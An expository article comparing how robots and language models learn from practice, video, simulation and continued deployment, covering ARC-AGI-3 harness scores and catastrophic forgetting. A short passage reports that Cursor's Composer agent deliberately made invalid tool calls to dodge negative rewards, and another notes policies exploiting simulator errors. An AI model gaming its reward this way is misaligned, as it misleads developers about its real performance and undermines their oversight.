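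| Eleven kinds of laundry | 450 attempts alone, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Espresso | 414 attempts alone, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Cardboard boxes | Two rounds, each with 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled, after falling in the first round |

The T-shirt result is the clearest evidence for learning from outcomes, because nobody showed the robot anything new. In the other tasks, the corrections may account for some of the gain. After practice, the robot succeeded about 90% of the time or more on everything except the varied laundry, which the researchers tested with button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. It also made espresso for 13 hours straight.

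In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, which it had often failed to do. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. The paper's main text attributes the improvement to reinforcement learning alone, but an appendix lists several hundred corrections for this test, so the result is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than it first appears.

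While practising, the robot relied on people to judge its attempts, correct some of them, and put the shirts and cups back afterwards. It also did little deliberate exploring, so new solutions had to come from chance variation in its movements or from human corrections.

### Faster practice and larger fleets in 2026

A robot can learn a narrow skill with very little practice if it starts with a good model. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) left a large vision-language-action model unchanged and trained a small network to adjust its suggested movements during the hardest few seconds of a task. Each task took 400 to 1,000 attempts, which produced 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data. The success rate for driving in a small screw rose from 20% to 65%.

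The robot also learned to plug in an Ethernet cable, and half of its attempts at the insertion were faster than every human demonstration. When the plug caught, the robot kept pressing and wiggled it slightly, which nobody had demonstrated. This supports Silver and Sutton's claim that an agent can discover things its teachers never showed it, though the discovery was small. Practice also depended on the earlier imitation. When Xu and colleagues removed the penalty for departing from the large model's suggestions, performance fell more than when they removed any other part of the method.

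Several robots can pool what they learn. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one shared model on 16 two-armed robots that restocked groceries, brewed tea and mixed cocktails, among other tasks. After a few hours of practice, the model's success rate averaged 95% across eight tasks. The gains were largest on tasks that took three to five minutes.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of 96 robots that learned from both successes and failures. When an attempt failed, a program took up to three seconds of observations from near its end and searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. The model then trained more often on what the successful robots had done at those moments, and it never imitated the failures. In phone packaging, successes rose from 95 to 118 out of 120 attempts on two robots that had supplied none of the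 training data. People had first provided demonstrations and corrections, and they still judged the attempts and reset the scenes.

A model can also benefit from other models' practice. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a general model that learned from recordings of many robots, including those run by the specialised π∗0.6 models, with notes on the speed and quality of each attempt. It matched the specialists at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. Some robot had to practise for this to work, but not necessarily the one that later did the job. The general model also folded T-shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although its training data included no examples of those arms folding laundry. It succeeded about as often as experienced human operators did on their first attempts with the same arms.

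Its limits were clearer when the robot was asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It managed only part of the task, but did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company searched its data and found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer and some footage from a public dataset. It concedes that the data are too large and varied to trace exactly where the ability came from.

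### Learning mostly from video

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) replaced most physical experience with watching video. Their model first learned by predicting hidden parts of more than a million hours of internet video. It predicted an abstract summary of each hidden part rather than its pixels, so it could ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

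Internet video shows what happens but not the commands that would make a robot do it. The researchers therefore kept the video network fixed and trained a second network to predict how a given movement of a robot arm would change the summary. They trained it on less than 62 hours of recordings of people steering an arm, including failed attempts. They gave it no reward and did not tell it which attempts had succeeded.

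To use the robot, somebody supplies a picture of the goal. Let $z$ be the summary of the current camera image, $s$ the arm's position, $z_g$ the summary of the goal picture, and $P$ the second network. The system looks for the movements

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a} \lVert P(a; s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

which should bring the scene closest to the goal. It tests 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, concentrating on the best ones. The robot makes the first movement, looks again and repeats the search. Choosing each movement takes 16 seconds.

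Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories whose robots had supplied none of the data. The arm always reached the position shown in the picture. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. A model trained by imitation succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. These figures are rough because each laboratory ran ten trials per object. The system needed pictures of the intermediate steps, and the researchers had to try several camera positions to find one that worked well.

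A robot that has already learned from video how objects behave may therefore need only tens of hours of movement data to learn roughly what its commands do. None of that data came from the model's own actions, which counts against the claim that a learner must act while it learns, at least for simple tasks and moderate reliability. But people had to move a real arm to record the data, and the finished system depended on seeing the result of each movement.

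In later work in the same line, *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models on 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions, over 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2 used. The data cover 12 kinds of robot, so the larger dataset doesn't show that 62 hours were too few for one arm. Planning improved predictably with more computation. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while those with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed.

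### Practising in simulation

Engineers can also train a robot's policy in a physics simulator and then copy it to a real machine, which is called simulation-to-real transfer. Falls in a simulator damage no hardware, and thousands of simulated robots can practise at once. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues spent about 20 minutes training a four-legged robot this way to walk over uneven ground, and the policy then worked on the real robot.

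No simulator gets friction, weight and motor behaviour exactly right. One remedy is to vary these properties at random between simulated attempts, since a policy that works across all the variations has a better chance of working on a real robot. OpenAI used this method in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, with the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The real hand solved the cube 60% of the time when the scramble took 15 turns to undo, but only 20% of the time when it took 26.

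Another remedy is to measure the real machine. In 2019 Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues recorded how a four-legged robot's motors responded to commands, trained a network to predict those responses, and added the network to their simulator. The resulting policy worked on the real robot without further practice. So a robot may need almost no physical practice to learn to walk, but someone still has to measure how its hardware behaves.

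Cloth, liquids and delicate contact are harder to simulate than walking. Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* reports that two Physical Intelligence researchers think simulated data alone cannot prepare a robot for the complexity of physical environments. Sequoia has invested in Physical Intelligence, whose methods rely on real robots. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a policy may exploit errors in a learned simulator and appear better than it is, as the shopping agent of Mao and colleagues did. It concludes that learned simulators can usefully generate extra practice but cannot replace measurements of physical outcomes.

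### Brooks and the world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that robots relied too much on internal models. In "Intelligence without reason" (1991), he wrote that "the world is its own best model". Many earlier robots built a description of a room, made a plan from it and then carried out the plan. Brooks objected that such descriptions are incomplete and soon out of date. He thought a robot should look at the room again whenever it needs to know something.

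Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, collected empty drink cans. Its hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers, and its arm pulled back whenever the hand had closed. So if a person handed Herbert a can, the robot would take it away just as it would a can it had found itself.

Current robots partly follow this advice. V-JEPA 2 looks again after every movement because its predictions get worse further ahead. Xu and colleagues describe a model that plans 50 steps, or one second, but may carry out only the first 20 before looking again. But both systems depend on elaborate internal representations, which Brooks thought mostly got in the way of simple intelligence. A robot can't learn what a portafilter is for by looking at an espresso machine. The theorem of Richens and colleagues suggests that a robot with many long-term goals would need a world model anyway.

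Brooks also argued from evolution. Simple animals took far longer to evolve than language and reasoning did, so he concluded that moving and perceiving were the hard part, and that the rest would be fairly simple once they were in place. He was right that movement is hard, since language models were winning medals in mathematics before robots could reliably fold a button-up shirt. But engineers built models of language and images without solving movement first, and then used those models to help robots move. This shows that a machine can learn in the opposite order from evolution, although the people who wrote its training text had bodies.

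### Robots and language models compared

A language model can practise by giving single answers that a program checks, as in basic RLVR, or by taking many steps on a live computer. The table compares both with a robot's practice in the physical world.

| | Robot | Single checked answers | Live computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible trials | Hundreds or thousands per task | Millions | Many thousands, at greater cost |
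| Can the situation be reset? | Roughly, usually by a person | Exactly | Exactly on a saved virtual machine, but not on outside websites |
| Are errors reversible? | Often not | Yes | Yes on an isolated machine, not always elsewhere |
| Delay before the reward | Seconds to minutes | Until the answer is complete | Minutes to hours |
| Observations | Images and joint positions, many times a second | The problem and the model's own text | Text or screenshots after each action |
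| Actions | Continuous movements | Separate tokens | Separate commands, clicks and keystrokes |
| Source of the reward | Usually a person who sees the result | A program | A program that checks the final state, or a judge |
| Do the learner's actions select its data? | Yes | Only through its own reasoning | Yes |

A robot can make far fewer attempts than a language model in the same time. If an attempt at folding a T-shirt takes 200 seconds, one robot can make at most 432 attempts a day. A single GRPO update with 16 attempts at each of 128 problems would take that robot almost five days, whereas a language model can make all 2,048 attempts at once. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the resources needed to learn from scratch by trial and error as a reason for robots to start with knowledge from elsewhere. The gap in the number of attempts is a difference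 of degree, though, and using more robots reduces it.

A deeper difference is that engineers can restore a computer exactly to a saved state, but they can't put a crumpled shirt back in exactly the same position. GRPO relies on identical starts, which a robot can only approximate. A value function is therefore more useful for robots, because it lets them compare an attempt with what usually happens in similar situations.

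Whether an error can be undone depends partly on whether someone can reset the situation. A model can start a mathematics problem again after a wrong answer, but someone has to wipe up the coffee a robot spills, and wear on its gripper is permanent. In the fleet of 96 robots, a local fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, or about once per robot every 35 hours. A robot therefore cannot explore as freely as a model that answers questions.

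Language models, like robots, can take many steps before they get a reward. A robot that works for ten minutes issues 30,000 commands first, and a language model may write that many tokens on one hard mathematics problem and many more as an agent. Both can reduce the number of decisions by treating several small actions as one. On the Ethernet task, Xu and colleagues found that methods that chose one movement at a time failed to learn effectively, while their own method chose ten at once. Robots differ in that their surroundings may change while they compute the next movement. V-JEPA 2 can take 16 seconds over each movement because a cup on a table stays still, but it could not catch a falling one.

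Cameras supply far more raw data than a terminal does. Even one of V-JEPA 2's small colour images contains almost 200,000 numbers. But much of this data is repetitive, and a rich observation teaches a model little if training doesn't use it. π∗0.6's value function learns to predict only how soon an attempt will succeed, whereas V-JEPA 2 learns to predict the next scene. The difference in richness is a matter of degree, and robots also differ from one another in what they sense. π∗0.6, for example, received joint positions and images but no touch data.

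Continuous actions expose a robot to the small, growing errors that Simchowitz and colleagues analysed. The distinction between continuous actions and tokens is not absolute, since RT-2 turned movements into tokens and π∗0.6 also learned to predict a tokenised version of its movements during training. But tokenised movements must still be accurate, because a plug that is a millimetre off misses the socket.

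In these experiments, physics determined whether the shirt ended up folded, but a person decided whether the fold was good enough. A proof checker can verify a language model's proof without a human judge. This doesn't fit the usual picture of robots learning from nature and language models learning from people. The robot's reward is still grounded in the physical outcome, because the person saw what happened before giving it.

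A robot's actions also affect the data it learns from. When it moves its wrist, it changes what its wrist camera records, and when it drops a cup, it then observes a dropped cup. In single-answer training, only the model's reasoning affects its later inputs. More of this training would not remove the difference, because no number of isolated answers would show the model the effects of its answers.

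### Where a live computer belongs

When a language model works on a live computer, its commands affect what it reads next, just as a robot's actions affect what it senses next. The model can learn to investigate, notice its own mistakes and recover from them, which single-answer training gives it less opportunity to do.

An agent that trains on an isolated virtual machine keeps the main advantages of practising on text, but it loses some of them when engineers connect the machine to the outside world. For example, it can't take back an email that a customer has read. An agent that handles real orders is therefore closer to a robot than to a model solving mathematics problems, even though everything it observes is text.

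Training an agent on a computer still leaves out most of what makes robots difficult to train. A wrong command may have serious results, but the agent can usually repeat the right one exactly, and the screen usually stays the same while the agent decides what to do. However long it practised on a computer, it would not learn how hard to grip a paper cup unless somebody had measured that and written it down.

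## Learning that continues after a system is deployed

The weights of most language models and robots stop changing before anyone uses them. Sutton and Javed think this cannot work in the long run, because no amount of training beforehand can prepare an agent for everything it will meet.

### The big world hypothesis

They call their reason the big world hypothesis. On Sequoia's podcast, Sutton described the world as "massively more complex than your mind, than any agent". He thinks this is obvious, since the world contains many other agents, each with its own mind. An agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and the best one depends on which part of the world it is in.

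Imagine an app that predicts delivery times but can store only one number. Deliveries take 20 minutes in one town and 40 in another, and the app's owner moves between the two every few months. The best fixed prediction is 30 minutes, which is always 10 minutes out. Suppose instead that the app moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new result. After a move it starts 20 minutes out, but ten deliveries later the error is down to

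$$20 \times 0.8^{10} \approx 2.1 \text{ minutes}$$

The app that keeps learning does better, even though neither town ever changes.

An app with room for two numbers could store one for each town and stop learning. The hypothesis implies that this only postpones the problem, because there are always more towns, drivers and roadworks than the app has room for. Researchers have usually modelled this shortage of room by putting an explicit limit on the agent. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes such limits as ad hoc and instead makes the agent part of the environment it is learning about, so the agent is constrained no matter how large its capacity is.

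The world almost certainly contains more detail than any agent can store, such as the wear in one particular robot's motors. How much of that detail an agent needs is less clear and depends on its job. The argument shows only that an agent has to adapt, not that its weights have to change. A network with fixed weights that reads the last ten delivery times and predicts their average would also adjust to a new town.

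### Adapting through context and notes

A language model can adapt in the same way. Its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, includes the user's messages and the output of commands the model has run. The model can also write notes to a file and read them in a later conversation. These methods differ from changing the weights in several ways.

| | Text in the context window | Notes in files | Changed weights |
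|---|---|---|---|
| How long does it last? | Until the conversation ends or the text no longer fits | As long as somebody keeps the files | Until later training overwrites it |
| How much fits? | As much as the window holds | Almost anything, but the model uses only what it rereads | A great deal, but everything shares the same weights |
| What does it cost? | Processing the text | Finding and rereading the right notes | Training, but nothing extra at each use |
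| What can go wrong? | Early details drop out | The model omits or misreads something | Other knowledge suffers |

Rereading notes can take a lot of computation. A model that reads 10,000 tokens of notes before each of 1,000 tasks processes 10 million tokens, although storing intermediate results can avoid some of this work. But a person can open the notes and delete a mistake, which is much harder to do with a model's weights.

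Javed accepts that some knowledge can stay in the context, but he thinks an agent must also be able to change its weights. His example is people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, because everything they learned about walking depends on that sense. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Notes would probably not be enough, since nobody could write down what each muscle should do. Sutton adds that a language model got its concepts through training its weights, and he wants that process to continue.

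The example is convincing for walking, but many jobs that people give to language models depend on facts and rules that are easy to write down, like those in a new employee's handbook. Researchers need to test how well a model with fixed weights can perform in a situation that nobody has described to it.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of this kind. Its turn-based puzzle games come without stated rules or goals, so a player has to find out by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

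Models did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark at first, and the record was 7.8%, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. However, The Decoder reports that the official harness, the software that connects a model to the benchmark's games, discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's scores tripled when it kept the reasoning and summarised older text instead of cutting it off. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

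ARC Prize replied that it used the same setup for every company to make the comparison fair. It now reports scores from two kinds of harness. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called a provider adapter, also keeps the model's reasoning between moves. The table combines ARC Prize's published scores with the newer scores from the standard harness in Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

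| | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores of 97.5%, 99.9% and 100% come from provider adapters. ARC Prize also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%. Scores with the standard harness have also risen quickly. The Decoder had earlier reported 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a new record.

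At launch, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra had used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize later revised five of its metrics, according to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). ARC Prize also found that Astra wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan, much as a system could with a world model.

A model's results depend heavily on what it retains between moves. On the same "high" reasoning setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness, at a cost of about $40,700, and 99.9% with the adapter, which kept more of its reasoning, at about $18,800. The adapter probably improved the score and lowered the cost because the model did not have to work out the same things repeatedly.

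Good notes can make up for much of this. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests its ideas about a game with short bursts of actions, then records the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out, and any scripts worth reusing. It runs on a single graphics card without internet access, and its weights are not updated on the test games. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard.

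These results are strong evidence against the claim that a system has to change its weights to learn something new from experience. They are consistent with the weaker claim that a system must be able to act once it is in use. But the games are small enough that a model can keep a record of nearly everything that has happened in them. The big world hypothesis concerns much larger situations, such as the work of a company's accountant, who has to draw on years of experience with clients. The models had also been trained with rewards beforehand, which may have taught them how to explore.

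### Why new learning damages old knowledge

If context and notes are not enough, developers could keep training the model while people use it. Javed says that updating a whole model on one example at a time harms what it has already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A very small model shows how it happens. Suppose that a program predicts café bills by multiplying the number of coffees and cakes by a learned price for each. It has learned that a coffee costs £3, but it has never seen a cake and prices it at £0. It now sees a bill of £7 for one coffee and one cake. Standard training adjusts each price $w_i$ by

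$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i \times \text{error} \times x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the number of items and $\alpha_i$ is the step size, which controls how quickly that price changes. If the two step sizes are equal, the program splits the missing £4 between the prices and ends up with £5 for coffee and £2 for cake. It predicts the new bill correctly but is now wrong about coffee.

If the program had kept seeing bills for coffee alone, it would have corrected the mistake. Pretraining mixes millions of subjects together, so the model constantly corrects mistakes of this kind. But a deployed agent gets one stream of experience and may spend a month on a single subject. Engineers can mix old examples in with the new ones, but they have to store the old examples and keep training on them.

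Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". He proposes, in part, to give every weight its own step size and have the network learn these too. If coffee's step size were a hundredth of cake's, the program would settle on £3.04 for coffee and £3.96 for cake, and would forget almost nothing. It is hard to find out which of a model's billions of weights should hardly change.

A network can also lose the ability to learn, which is known as loss of plasticity. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported training a network on a series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a much simpler linear network. The later tasks were no harder, but the network had become worse at learning them.

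Sutton's explanation is that ordinary training starts with random weights and gradually uses up their variety. Continual backpropagation, the method that he and his colleagues propose, keeps adding more. It keeps a running score of how useful each unit in the network is:

$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\, u_i + (1 - \eta)\, |h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the output of unit $i$, the $w_{ik}$ are the weights on its connections to the next layer, and $\eta$ is slightly below 1, so that the score changes slowly. A unit scores low if it is seldom active or has little influence on later units. Periodically, the method replaces a few of the lowest-scoring units with new ones. The new units have random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so they do not change the network's output at first. The method does not replace them for a while, so that training has time to make them useful.

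Sutton calls this "generate and test", because the random weights generate candidates and ordinary training tests them. In the picture experiments, the method kept the network able to learn. It does not by itself prevent forgetting, and it might cause some, since a unit that matters only once a year will look useless for the rest of the year. Sutton wants to combine the method with learned step sizes. He and Javed hope to make the combination work in large networks at Oak Lab, but they have not yet shown that it does.

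### Why reward training forgets less

The method of training also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reward training with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model separately on three new skills: mathematics, answering chemistry questions and using software tools. They also trained a simulated robot to pick up a can. The reward depended only on success or failure, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

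To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks of general knowledge, programming and other abilities, and tested the robot on opening and closing drawers. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at the same level of new skill. With reward training, the old abilities hardly changed as the new one improved. Fine-tuning brought similar gains on the new task but consistently damaged the old abilities, most of all in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss.

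The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's behaviour on the new task had moved from its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the new task, $y$ is a possible answer, $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ is the trained one. This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence like the penalty in RLHF, but it averages over the original model's answers instead of the new model's.

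They could study it most precisely in a small network that had learned to recognise pictures of clothes and handwritten digits. The new task was to say whether a digit was odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the original network answers "4" with probability 0.6, "8" with probability 0.2, and an odd digit the rest of the time. Two trained networks could each be right 99% of the time:

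| | "4" | "8" | Odd digit | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Keeps its old preferences | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Learns to answer "8" | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2.74 |

Reward training tends towards the first solution, because the network is trained on answers it already gives and the reward doesn't favour one correct answer over another. Fine-tuning leads to whichever solution the teacher chose.

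The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the weights was a much worse predictor, accounting for between 34% and 58% of the variation in the small network.

Reward training also differs from fine-tuning by making wrong answers less likely. To test whether this explains why it causes less forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on only their own correct answers. These models forgot about as little as models with full reward training. Models trained with a method that used wrong answers from another model forgot about as much as fine-tuned models. The reduced forgetting therefore came from training on answers the model generated itself (on-policy data).

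But a model can sometimes get this benefit without practising. The researchers worked out which correct labels would change the small network's behaviour least, and fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reward training. Fine-tuning on answers from a reward-trained network worked as well as reward training. Practice is a convenient way to find answers close to what the model already does, but a teacher who knew the model well enough could also supply them.

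If reward training favours solutions close to the starting model, this may also limit what a model learns and help explain why the training more often makes existing abilities reliable than adds new ones. The experiments taught each model one new task rather than hundreds in a row, and used models far smaller than the strongest ones. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger divergence from the starting model should damage old knowledge.

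### Learning from live users

Some companies already update models from live use. Cursor has done this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. In a September 2025 post, the company gave a simple example of a reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If a programmer accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

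$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

Cursor wanted on-policy data, so it had to release each new version before it could collect data for the next update. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. It made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had to ignore far fewer.

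By March 2026, Cursor was also updating its coding agent, Composer, from live use, in cycles of about five hours. In a comparison on real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code about 2% more often, and users sent about 3% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are small, but a company can repeat the cycle many times. How long an edit stays in the code is also a better grounded signal than whether someone accepted it at first glance.

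The agent also learned to avoid negative rewards by deliberately making an invalid tool call when it was likely to fail, because Cursor had been discarding attempts that contained one. The company fixed this by counting such attempts as failures. An agent that learns from live users can pick up bad behavior while they are relying on it, so its developers have to keep checking what it has learned.

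Javed counts Tab and Composer as examples of continual learning but calls the method inefficient. Cursor pools data from many users before each update, which limits the damage any single example can do. But pooling also makes it hard for one programmer to teach the model something specific. If 100,000 people use the model and one of them prefers an unusual style, the shared weights will hardly reflect that preference. Javed would like each user to be able to teach their own version of the model.

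### A controller that decides how to learn

At Cursor, people decide which data to use, when to train and which version to release. Dupoux and colleagues want a machine to make such decisions itself. In their design, System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and System M controls both.

Systems A and B would help each other. A toddler who has watched enough objects to know that buttons do things can explore a new toy less randomly. System A can similarly give System B a simplified description of the situation and predict what an action will do. Its prediction errors can also serve as a reward for curiosity. System B can collect useful data for System A, as when the toddler turns the toy over to see the back.

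System M would choose between these ways of learning without processing the images or movements itself. It would receive a few simple signals: how uncertain the system is, whether something important such as a face has appeared, and, if the system has a body, whether it is tired or in pain. It would use these signals to connect and disconnect the system's other parts, including a memory of past events. When the toddler watches a friend play, System M would send what the toddler sees to System A. When the toddler's turn comes, System M would switch on System B. During sleep, it would shut off the senses and muscles and replay memories for Systems A and B to learn from.

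Dupoux and colleagues propose that System M's rules stay fixed during an agent's life, and that the outer loop, their counterpart to evolution, should find them. They admit this may seem extreme, because people pick up new ways of learning at school. They answer that a fixed controller could still direct attention to a teacher, and that much of the rest could follow from this.

Much of the design exists only on paper.

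| | What researchers have built | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| System A | Models that learn from text, images and video | Letting the system find its own data |
| System B | Agents that learn from rewards in games, on computers and in robots | Learning quickly in open-ended settings without a carefully designed reward |
| A and B together | Game-playing programs that learn a world model and plan with it | Switching freely between observing and acting |
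| System M | Separate pieces, such as programs that pick informative examples or decide how long to plan | One controller that does all of this |
| The outer loop | Methods that work in fairly simple settings | A search over millions of simulated lives |

The third row conflicts with Sutton's remark on the podcast that nobody had yet built a system that learns a model and then plans with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go and video games this way, seems to be one. Javed made a more careful claim, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself, such as the private vocabulary that athletes develop for their own movements.

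The outer loop may be the hardest part to build. Each simulated life gives the search only one result, and within that life the agent might need millions of examples. The simulator would have to be realistic, varied and much faster than real time. Dupoux and colleagues call their design a blueprint and think fully autonomous learning of this breadth is "probably decades away". They also expect such learning to make AI harder to control, because an agent that chooses what to learn may drift from its developers' aims. They suggest that people should be able to inspect System M and intervene in it.

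One test they propose is to count how many attempts such a system needs to learn a new video game and compare that number with people's. A good score would not show that a system needed this architecture, because models with fixed weights already do very well on ARC-AGI-3, a similar test. Another proposed test is to measure how many hours of exposure a system needs to learn a language as well as a child does. This would be more demanding, provided that the system had not been pretrained on that language.
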